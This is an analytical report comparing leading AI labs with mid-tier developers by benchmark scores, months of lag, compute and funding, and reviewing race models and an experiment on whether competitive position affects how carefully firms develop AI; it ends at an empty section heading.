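# Leading AI labs and mid-tier developers: how competitive position shapes safety incentives, influence and responsibility

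## Which AI developers lead, and how far behind are the others?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from enormous amounts of text, and usually images and code, to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Training a strong one takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, which few companies can afford. In late 2026, the most capable models come from Anthropic and OpenAI, both in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Amazon in the United States, Mistral in France, and Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China also train large models, but they trail by some months or more.

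Developers' relative positions matter for safety because the strongest models can do the most harm, and because companies often cite their position to explain how careful they are willing to be. A leading company may feel that it has room to slow down, or that it has too much to lose by doing so. A company that is behind may cut corners to catch up, or argue that the worst dangers are for others to deal with. These arguments depend on who leads and by how much, which is harder to establish than published rankings suggest.

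The frontier is the highest level of AI capability reached at a given time. A leading lab is a developer whose best models are at or near the frontier. In this report, the leading labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A mid-tier developer trains its own large general-purpose models but trails the leading labs. Its lag is the number of months its best model is behind the frontier. Some mid-tier developers are a few months behind, and others are much further back. A firm that only builds products on other developers' models belongs to neither group.

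A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. The leading labs keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet; these models are called closed. Many mid-tier developers publish their weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the models. Most research on lag compares these open-weight models with closed ones, which is roughly the same as comparing mid-tier developers with leading labs, though some companies, such as Meta, have models of both kinds.

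### Five things "position" can mean

People who call a company "ahead" may mean any of five things, and a company can rank high on one and low on another.

People who rank AI developers usually compare the capability of released models, because outsiders can test those. But every developer has a model before it can sell it, and the leading labs have stronger models than the ones they sell. Part of the delay before release is occasionally public. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on September 30 and to the public on October 13. How long the company had used the model internally before giving it to partners is unknown. Unreleased models may matter more for safety than released ones, because a company can use them for its own research before anyone outside has examined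 them.

The computing power a company can use to train and run models limits what it can build next. Most public figures are national. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, and that the amount of new capacity doubles every nine months. Mistral is unusual in having figures for a single model. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that its largest model, Mistral Large 4, was trained on 3,800 Nvidia chips in Mistral's own European data centres. *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, rounds this to 4,000 and gives the training time as about two months, which works out at five to six million chip-hours. By comparison, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had around 200,000 chips at its Memphis site in 2025.

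Funding pays for compute and staff, and determines how long a company can survive a bad year. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, according to 商傳媒, at a valuation above €21 billion. Google, Meta, Amazon and Alibaba can fund AI from older businesses, so a disappointing model does not threaten their survival as it might a start-up's.

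The last meaning is about ambition, specifically whether a company aims to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was beginning to aim for it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published a manifesto for "personal superintelligence" that July, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal that September. Google DeepMind and DeepSeek write of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board, which is a lower bar. Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers the phrase "powerful AI". These executives have investors to please, so their statements are weak evidence of what a company would do if it came close. Still, a company that wants only to sell good office software has a different goal from one that wants to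 build superintelligence, even if their current models score the same.

### Who leads in late 2026

Testers measure released models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Each benchmark covers little, so several groups combine many of them into an index, such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart write that in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 on that index. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and Bogaart and colleagues report that it scored 174, a record.

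Google DeepMind is the least obvious member of the top group of three. For much of 2026 it appeared to be behind the other two. In early September, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored only 157 on Epoch's index. Gemini 4 Argon raised the company's score to 166 in October, level with Claude Fable 5.1, a model about six weeks older. Google does better still on a second index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on November 17, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5. Having a model ranked between two of Anthropic's best puts Google at or near the frontier. Google also designs its own AI chips, and the supply is growing fast. Bogaart and colleagues report that Broadcom, its manufacturing partner, doubled the computing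 power it shipped in these chips between two quarters of 2026. Google DeepMind's London base and American owner complicate the question of who controls it, but they don't lower its position among developers.

Meta is harder to place. In September its Muse Spark 1.3 was about level with GPT-6 Astra and two of Anthropic's models as a coding agent, a program that writes and tests software on its own, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In late October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the fifth version of its Intelligence Index, another Meta model, Muse Wonder Full, led one of the index's nine tests. But Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places overall, and Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50 points, so no Meta model the firm tested can have scored above 50. Meta's open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, scored about half that. Whether Meta is a leading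 lab therefore depends on the model and the task, though it is among the leaders in money and declared ambition.

xAI, now SpaceXAI, is hard to rank because its results don't match its resources. Its Grok 4 briefly topped an earlier version of the same index in July 2025, and few companies own as many chips. But in the October 2026 results, no xAI model ranks in the top six or leads any of the nine tests. With that much hardware, the company could regain the lead with one good training run, so current scores alone may understate its position.

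### How to turn a score into months

A gap of 12 points means little to readers who don't know the index well, so researchers convert scores into time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the usual method, which is to look back from the day a developer published a model's weights to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. The lag is the number of days between the two. If x is the open model's score and F(s) is the best closed score available on day s, the lag for a model published on day t is t minus the earliest s for which F(s) ≥ x.

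Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, measured how far models trail the leader using Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a companion to the Intelligence Index that puts old and new models on one continuous scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. By December 3, the lag had grown to 93 days, about three months, because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scores 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days, about six months, before December 3. The leader on December 3, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Ergo is nearly twice as far behind as Kimi in time but only about one and a half times as far behind in points, because the frontier does not rise at an even pace.

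Other estimates also put the best open-weight models three months behind, give or take a month or two. Epoch AI calculated an average lag of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its own index; its *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months using data from METR, an evaluation group that measures how long a task, in hours of human work, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For closed models that length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5).

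Epoch AI found that the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing the 8-point gap by that rate gives a lag of nearly seven months, while looking back to when a frontier model first matched the follower's score gives four. Both calculations are valid, but they differ because the frontier moves in jumps, so a follower can match a four-month-old model and still score well below one released last week.

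The lag appears longer in cybersecurity, which is treated separately because a model that can break into computer systems is among the clearer dangers. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model in October 2026, with a score of 160 on the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, so the frontier had passed GLM-5.3's level six to seven months earlier. The frontier had since reached 171.

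Two government bodies broadly agree, though with a wider range. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. More recently, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi performed about as well as the Anthropic model, which dates from June 2026, on three simulated networks. That would put the lag at about five months, measured from the Anthropic model's release to the publication of Kimi's weights.

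The best available measure of Mistral's position is its score on the Intelligence Index. Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 38 in early October, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. 商傳媒 adds that this placed it 64th among 225 models. Three weeks later, a new version of the index gave it 25 points, level with Muse Spark Open, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote from a report in the French outlet ActuIA. On the same version, DeepSeek's and Z.ai's best published models each scored 32, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Converting Mistral's score into a lag in months would require the date when a closed model first reached 25. But closed models must have reached 25 no later than they reached 32, so on this index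 Mistral's lag must be at least as long as DeepSeek's or Z.ai's. Mistral does better on cybersecurity, where the preview matched one of Z.ai's smaller models. Mistral calls Large 4 competitive with the strongest open models, but Maier's description, "mid-pack", fits the independent scores better.

### The developers side by side

The table compares five kinds of position. All scores are from the fifth version of the Intelligence Index. Le Fil IA is the source for Mistral and Meta's open model, and Artificial Analysis's October and November publications are the source for the rest. OpenAI's 62 is GPT-6 Astra's 57 plus the five points its successor gained. The lags come from Raschka, AISI and Barry. "Unknown" marks cells without a reliable public figure.

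| Developer | Released models | Lag | Unreleased models | Compute | Money | Aims at superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | First, with Claude Fable 5.2 (Nov 2026) | At the frontier | Stronger; margin unknown | Unknown | $13bn raised (Sept 2025) | Unclear; "powerful AI" |
| OpenAI (US) | 62, second (Nov 2026) | At or near the frontier | Stronger; margin unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes (Jan 2025) |
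| Google DeepMind (UK, US owner) | 60 (Nov 2026) | Near the frontier | Stronger; margin unknown | Google's own chips; total unknown | Google's other businesses | General AI |
| Meta (US) | 50 at most; open model 25 (Oct 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Advertising business | Yes (July 2025) |
| xAI / SpaceXAI (US) | Outside the first six (Oct 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | About 200,000 chips at one site (2025) | Unknown | Unknown |
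| Amazon (US) | 323 on the Progress Index, leader 368 (Dec 2026) | 177 days (Dec 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Retail and cloud businesses | Unknown |
| Mistral (France) | 25 (Oct 2026) | Unknown in months | Unknown | 3,800–4,000 chips for Large 4 (2026) | €3bn raised (Sept 2026) | Unknown |
| Moonshot (China) | 46 (Oct 2026) | 93 days (Dec 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alibaba (China) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Retail and cloud businesses | Yes (Sept 2025) |
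| DeepSeek (China) | 32 (Oct 2026) | 4–7 months on cyber (July 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | General AI |
| Z.ai (China) | 32 (Oct 2026) | 6–7 months on cyber (Oct 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Why the figures can mislead

The ranking of AI developers depends on the choice of test, as a change to one index showed in October 2026. On October 23, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Kimi, a mid-tier developer's model, had scored 55 on the Intelligence Index. That put it behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and ahead of two other leading labs' models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Four days later Artificial Analysis changed the index, and Kimi's score fell to 46. It now trailed all three labs' models, and its gap to the leader had grown from 3 points to 12.

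The new version gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or secret answers. This is one likely cause of the drop, because public test questions can end up in training data and make a model look more able than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a similar pattern, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. But Artificial Analysis also added scientific research tasks, on which Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%, while Kimi remained the best of all models on one test of work in a computer terminal. Part of the wider gap may therefore come from Kimi's weakness at particular tasks rather than from leaked questions.

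Old tests understate the leaders' advantage in another way. Once the leaders answer nearly every question correctly, their scores can barely rise, so the other developers seem to catch up. Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of 70 questions from its physics test because seven frontier models had solved them on all five attempts. Keeping them would have made the gap between first and tenth place look smaller. This is a reason to distrust long-run charts based on one fixed set of questions. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, therefore divides the years since 2022 into eras and judges early models by the benchmarks of their day.

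Benchmarks also favour work with a checkable answer. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI's researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, no model reliably met their standard. The closed frontier models did best on well-defined tasks like coding, but open-weight models struggled even with those, which a lag of three or four months on an index would not suggest. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, which Epoch AI lists among its results.

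Small differences between models are unreliable. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which leaves a 28% chance that the order is reversed. Estimates of the lag based on a single model also vary with release dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies the look-back method to the Intelligence Index and gets a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek released R1 one month later, and Raschka, using the Progress Index, puts it only 130 days (about four months) behind. The comparison is rough because the indexes differ, but DeepSeek is unlikely to have more than halved its distance from the frontier in a month. An average over several releases is more reliable than the latest estimate.

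The largest gap in the evidence concerns models that nobody outside the labs can test. Raschka warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a leading lab holds a model for h months before release and a follower holds its own for g months, the true lag is the measured lag plus h minus g. For example, if Anthropic held a model for four months and Moonshot held its own for one, Kimi's measured lag of three months would become a true lag of six. These holding times are hypothetical; the companies do not publish the real ones, which could change with every model.

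## Does falling behind make a developer less careful?

Safety work uses staff, time and compute that a developer could spend on building a stronger model, so a developer that is behind has an obvious reason to skip some of it. Most research on the question uses race models, which are mathematical games in which players choose how fast and how safely to develop a technology. These models only partly support the idea that mid-tier developers are less careful than leading labs. In some of them, a follower adds to the danger mainly by putting pressure on the leader. One experiment has also put people into a simplified race, but its evidence that falling behind makes them reckless is weaker than its title suggests.

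### How a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) describes several teams racing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

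The maximum ability, µ, determines how much ability matters relative to cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds at most one point to a team's score, which can easily decide a race when µ is 0.5 but rarely does when µ is 10.

In the model, a team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams and ranges from 0 to 1. When enmity is 1, a rival's success is worth no more to a team than a disaster. The teams are assumed to reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

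When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. If the best team leads the second by Δ and chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its AI then works with about that probability, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team, where e is the value it loses when the leader succeeds instead of it. The second team does better by overtaking if s − Δ is larger than s(1 − e), which means s is larger than Δ/e. The highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake is therefore Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

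With an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. A lead of 0.5 reduces that chance to 50%, and a lead of 1 reduces it to zero. When enmity is lower, a leader with the same lead chooses more safety. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

In this version, the second team never wins, so its own carelessness cannot cause the disaster. But the closer it is to the leader, the more it limits how careful the leader can be. By this logic, Moonshot, which is about three months behind, puts more pressure on the leading labs than a developer a year behind would.

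The model comes closer to the common assumption when each team knows only its own capability, because weaker teams then take more risk. A team's safety level is its capability divided by en − e + 1, up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the divisor is 2, so a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one with 1.6 chooses 0.8. But the strongest team still wins every time, and no other team is more careful than it is.

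The next table gives the chance of disaster from the authors' formulas when µ is 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each team has less to lose. A team that cuts its precautions might spoil a victory it would have had anyway, but its chance of that victory is only one in five among five equal teams, compared with one in two among two. More teams reduce the danger, however, when teams know only their own capability and ability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With µ (how much ability matters) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers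 the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

Knowledge of capabilities makes disaster more likely because a leader who knows that a rival is close will give up safety to stay in front, while a team that knows nothing has no such reason. It is always safest for teams to know no one's capability, including their own, but whether it is more dangerous for them to know only their own or everyone's can change. When µ and enmity are both 0.5, two teams face a 67% chance of disaster if they know both capabilities and a 78% chance if each knows only its own.

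These percentages show only the direction of an effect, because nobody knows whether a three-month lag corresponds to a Δ of 0.1 or 0.9, or what number would describe the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic. The teams also choose only once, whereas real developers watch each other and respond all the time.

### What people did in a simplified race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. Each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points straight away. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, two Unsafe players earned 2 each, and when the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the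 Safe player 0.6. The race could end after any round from the fifth on, with a 20% chance each time. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, or split them in a tie.

A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk set for their group, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance.

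Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's taste for risk, measured with a choice among six gambles, to predict how they played. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants in both the 60% and 90% groups played Unsafe about 56% of the time. A 10% group, added later, played Unsafe 64% of the time, so the risk had some effect once it was low enough.

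The rules may explain why a maximum risk of 90% deterred so few people. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize at a 10% risk of a setback, and their expected earnings rise to about 99 points. Playing Unsafe once therefore raised expected earnings in every group, at least against an opponent who always chose Safe.

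The claim in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their predictions failed. Such results need more caution, because anyone who looks for many patterns will find some by chance. Two of the statistical models include every combination of the players' last moves and their positions. Both link being further ahead to less Unsafe play when both players have just played Safe. This link is barely significant in the model that also accounts for a player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). The p-value is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. At face value, one more step of lead lowers the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter.

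The direction reverses after a player's own Unsafe move, when being ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play. Simpler models without the combinations show the same pattern, but it isn't significant. Winners played Unsafe more often on average than losers, which is unsurprising when Unsafe moves a player faster. This makes position hard to interpret, because people who like to play Unsafe tend to get ahead, and that could hide a real tendency to play Unsafe among those who have fallen behind. The researchers warn that their results are associations and don't isolate causes.

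The opponent's last move predicts a switch to Unsafe better than position does. After playing Safe, a player had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just played Unsafe (p ≤ 0.002 in both full models). The evidence is weaker in the preregistered type of analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play and yields p = 0.057 for the opponent's move and p = 0.064 for position. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences in how aggressive the pairs were, although copying can also make a pair aggressive.

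To explain the pattern, Fernández Domingos and Han built a small evolutionary model in which players tend to adopt whatever strategy earns the most. When the maximum risk is 10%, always playing Unsafe does best. At 60%, the best strategy is to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. They designed these strategies after seeing the data, so the model offers an explanation but doesn't test it.

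The paper's title therefore overstates the results. "Drives" implies a cause, but there is little evidence that competitive position even correlates with unsafe moves. A title about matching a rival's unsafe moves would fit the results better. If real developers behave the same way, a leading lab that visibly cuts corners could make the whole field less careful, including companies well behind it.

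The experiment also left out harm to other people, which is the danger that matters most with AI. Only a winner could suffer a setback, and it hurt no one else, so a player who expected to lose could play Unsafe without expecting a setback. A mid-tier developer that neglects safety may harm other people even if it never takes the lead.

### Why equal competitors still race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a danger that everyone shares. Its three labs are identical, so none leads or trails at the start. The model therefore cannot test whether falling behind changes behaviour, but it does show how much haste competition can produce when nobody is behind.

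The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. The danger grows with the models' capability and the speed of progress, and shrinks as safety knowledge builds up. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A lab that slows down therefore reaches each dangerous stage with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer there.

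A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a large commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. A lab with a one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a one-third chance if all three are level.

If one of three labs waits another month, its expected payoff falls by 2.75%, of which 0.25% is because income arrives later and 2.5% is because its odds of winning the prize get worse. But its delay removes only a third of the danger that a month's delay by all three would remove. The lab will therefore wait only if a month's joint delay would cut the cumulative hazard, Gan's measure of total danger, by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. In symbols, this hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the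 advantage of arriving a month earlier and π the prize's share of the industry's value. A common rule would slow all three labs together and leave their odds of winning unchanged. Each lab would then lose only the 0.25% from delayed income, so the hurdle would be 33 times lower.

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
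| Three labs, with no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The first row of results is mostly assumed. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research. Gan then chose the value of κ that makes the labs in the model do so. Gan also assumed the size of the prize, a discount rate of 3% a year and a doubling of compute every six months. The model calculates the 69 months and the 6% from these inputs.

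Some of the conclusions are more sensitive to the inputs than others. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers it to 3.8%, but the racing hurdle is about 7 times the common one instead of 33 times. If the full-speed chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs choose to spend exactly half their compute on capability research, because delayed income and the shared hazard already push them past half. The conclusions also depend on safety research being useful. If labs learned nothing from it, waiting would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them.

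Gan also tries to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of the shared hazard. Removing the prize contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. Removing it second, after making each lab count all the danger its own research adds, closes only 39%. The average of the two figures is 65%, or 44% in the scenario with a lower chance of catastrophe. Both effects are large, and which is larger depends on how dangerous the technology is.

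One lab's restraint achieves little compared with a rule that binds all three labs. If one lab drops to the research share that such a rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from the common rule. Most of that fall comes from the restrained lab itself, since the risk would have dropped to about 61% even if its rivals had changed nothing. Gan draws a similar lesson about a voluntary White House accord on AI safety, which sets no limit on speed.

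Open publication works better in the model, as long as it is complete and immediate. If every lab publishes its capability findings at once, all three work from the same knowledge, so none can get ahead by hurrying. Each lab's research also advances everyone's models, so each lab bears all the danger its work adds. The labs therefore slow to the pace that a common rule would set, without needing the rule. Gan lists how real conditions differ: publication comes late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals read the findings too. Publishing an open-weight model after months of secret work is very different from the ideal case.

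### More competitors, and what one promise can do

Gan's labs race harder as their number grows, and Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find something similar with a different setup in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms that each want to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. The firms benefit on average from reaching AGI only if their number is below a critical level. Above that level, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

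Giving every firm more money or chips always brings the goal closer. When there are few competitors, it can also lower the risk of a catastrophe, because firms can put more into safety as well as speed. With many competitors, it makes a catastrophe more likely. Helping a struggling mid-tier developer could therefore make it more careful or make the race worse, depending on how many others have a real chance of winning. A developer that nobody expects to reach the front adds little pressure, even if it trains large models.

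The models differ on whether one company can slow the others by promising to be careful. The University of Chicago article reports that rivals should slow down too if the promise is convincing. In Gan's model, when labs start out equal and one holds back slightly, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of a lab's value and speed up if it is small. With three labs, the dividing line is a prize worth three times that value, which is exactly the prize Gan assumes. A larger act of restraint slows the rivals in Gan's baseline, but only partway.

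In the model from Armstrong and colleagues, a safety promise can make the leader lose the race but still reduce the chance of disaster. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and the leader has a lead of 0.2 and promises a safety level of 0.6. The follower can then win with a safety level of just under 0.4. Without the promise, the leader would have chosen a safety level of 0.2, so the promise lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to about 60%. However, the leader would have to give up its victory, which is a lot to ask of a company.

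### A follower that should race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. One can be ahead of the other, so the model deals with position directly. A safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety knowledge can handle, rises at a constant speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below it. Once the more capable firm goes above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits. This risk depends only on the leader's capability, so the follower's makes no difference until it catches up.

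Racing can be the right choice for the follower here. In the equilibrium called pacing, a firm that is behind always develops at full speed, while the leader may slow down or pause until the follower catches up. The two then advance together at the rate the safety threshold rises. In one numerical example, the leader starts exactly at the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower starts at 0.10. The leader advances at half speed to stay level with the threshold, while the follower advances at full speed. They meet at 0.30, and neither exceeds the threshold along the way.

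This works only if the leader expects the follower to stop racing once they are level. If the follower will keep racing regardless, the leader does better by racing from the start. In the same example, racing immediately would give the leader a payoff of 0.3448, only 1.5% more than the 0.3396 from slowing down first and racing later. One leader could therefore race from the start while another, with the same technology and risks, slows down, only because they expect different behavior from their followers.

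The level of risk, measured by a single number called the effective hazard, determines whether firms could end up either pacing or racing. Let g be the speed of the safety threshold, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing is impossible. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing everywhere cannot be an equilibrium. Between these two cutoffs, both outcomes are possible. This is the case in the example, where the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour pacing. But if safety is too far behind when the race begins, waiting for it to catch up costs too much, so the leader races forever.

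Hidden models make cooperation harder. If a firm can keep a new model secret for L months, it can break an agreement and build a lead of L(1 − g) months of full-speed work before its rival notices, where g is the rate at which the safety threshold rises, as a fraction of full speed. If g is one half, four months of secrecy would give the firm a two-month lead. The leading labs have unreleased models, so this is a real possibility. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the labs as one way to shorten the delay.

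This seems to contradict the earlier finding that knowledge of rivals raises the risk, but the difference lies in timing. Armstrong and colleagues let teams choose their safety only once, so a leader who learns that a rival is close can only give up safety in advance. Firms that can see each other slow down and respond can use the information, though even then more information can do harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that may suspect a rival of never being willing to stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, faster news of a rival's stop can at first make an early stop less likely, because each firm would rather wait and stop second.

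A follower may also have reason to hold back. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that must decide whether to use a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state doesn't use the technology unless it catches up, because it would take on the risk with little chance of overtaking the leader. A mid-tier developer with no realistic chance of reaching the frontier might hold back for the same reason, but it can earn money from a model that comes second, which may change its decision.

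### A careless follower can still be less dangerous

These models are better at explaining how hard developers race than at comparing the danger each developer creates. In the model from Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner can cause a disaster, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only the most capable firm can. Gan counts the danger from every lab but assumes that the labs start out the same. None of the models describes a developer that is careless with an AI system several months behind the best.

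Gan's numbers allow a rough comparison between a leader and a follower. On the 18-month path, AI takes about 15 months to make the first half of its capability gain and 3 months to make the second. A developer on the same path but three months behind, which is about Moonshot's measured lag, would be halfway when the leader finished. Gan assumes that each step in capability adds three times as much danger at the end of the path as at the midpoint. The follower could therefore be up to three times as reckless as the leader with each step without adding more danger per step, so a careful leader with a very strong model may well be the bigger threat.

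That comparison holds only for the moment when the leader finishes. The follower reaches the same capability three months later, and at Gan's assumed rate, three more months of safety research cut the danger by about 23%. The follower benefits only if it does that research itself or the leading labs share theirs. If its carelessness raised the danger by 30%, that would cancel the benefit.

Some harms also don't depend on a developer's rank. A model that can break into a hospital's computers keeps that ability after a better model comes out, although the hospital may by then have used the better model to repair its defences. To compare a reckless mid-tier developer with a careful leading lab, a race model would need a separate risk for each developer, based on what its AI can do, how well the developer controls it and how well other people can protect themselves by the time it comes out.

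## Do safety records match competitive standing?

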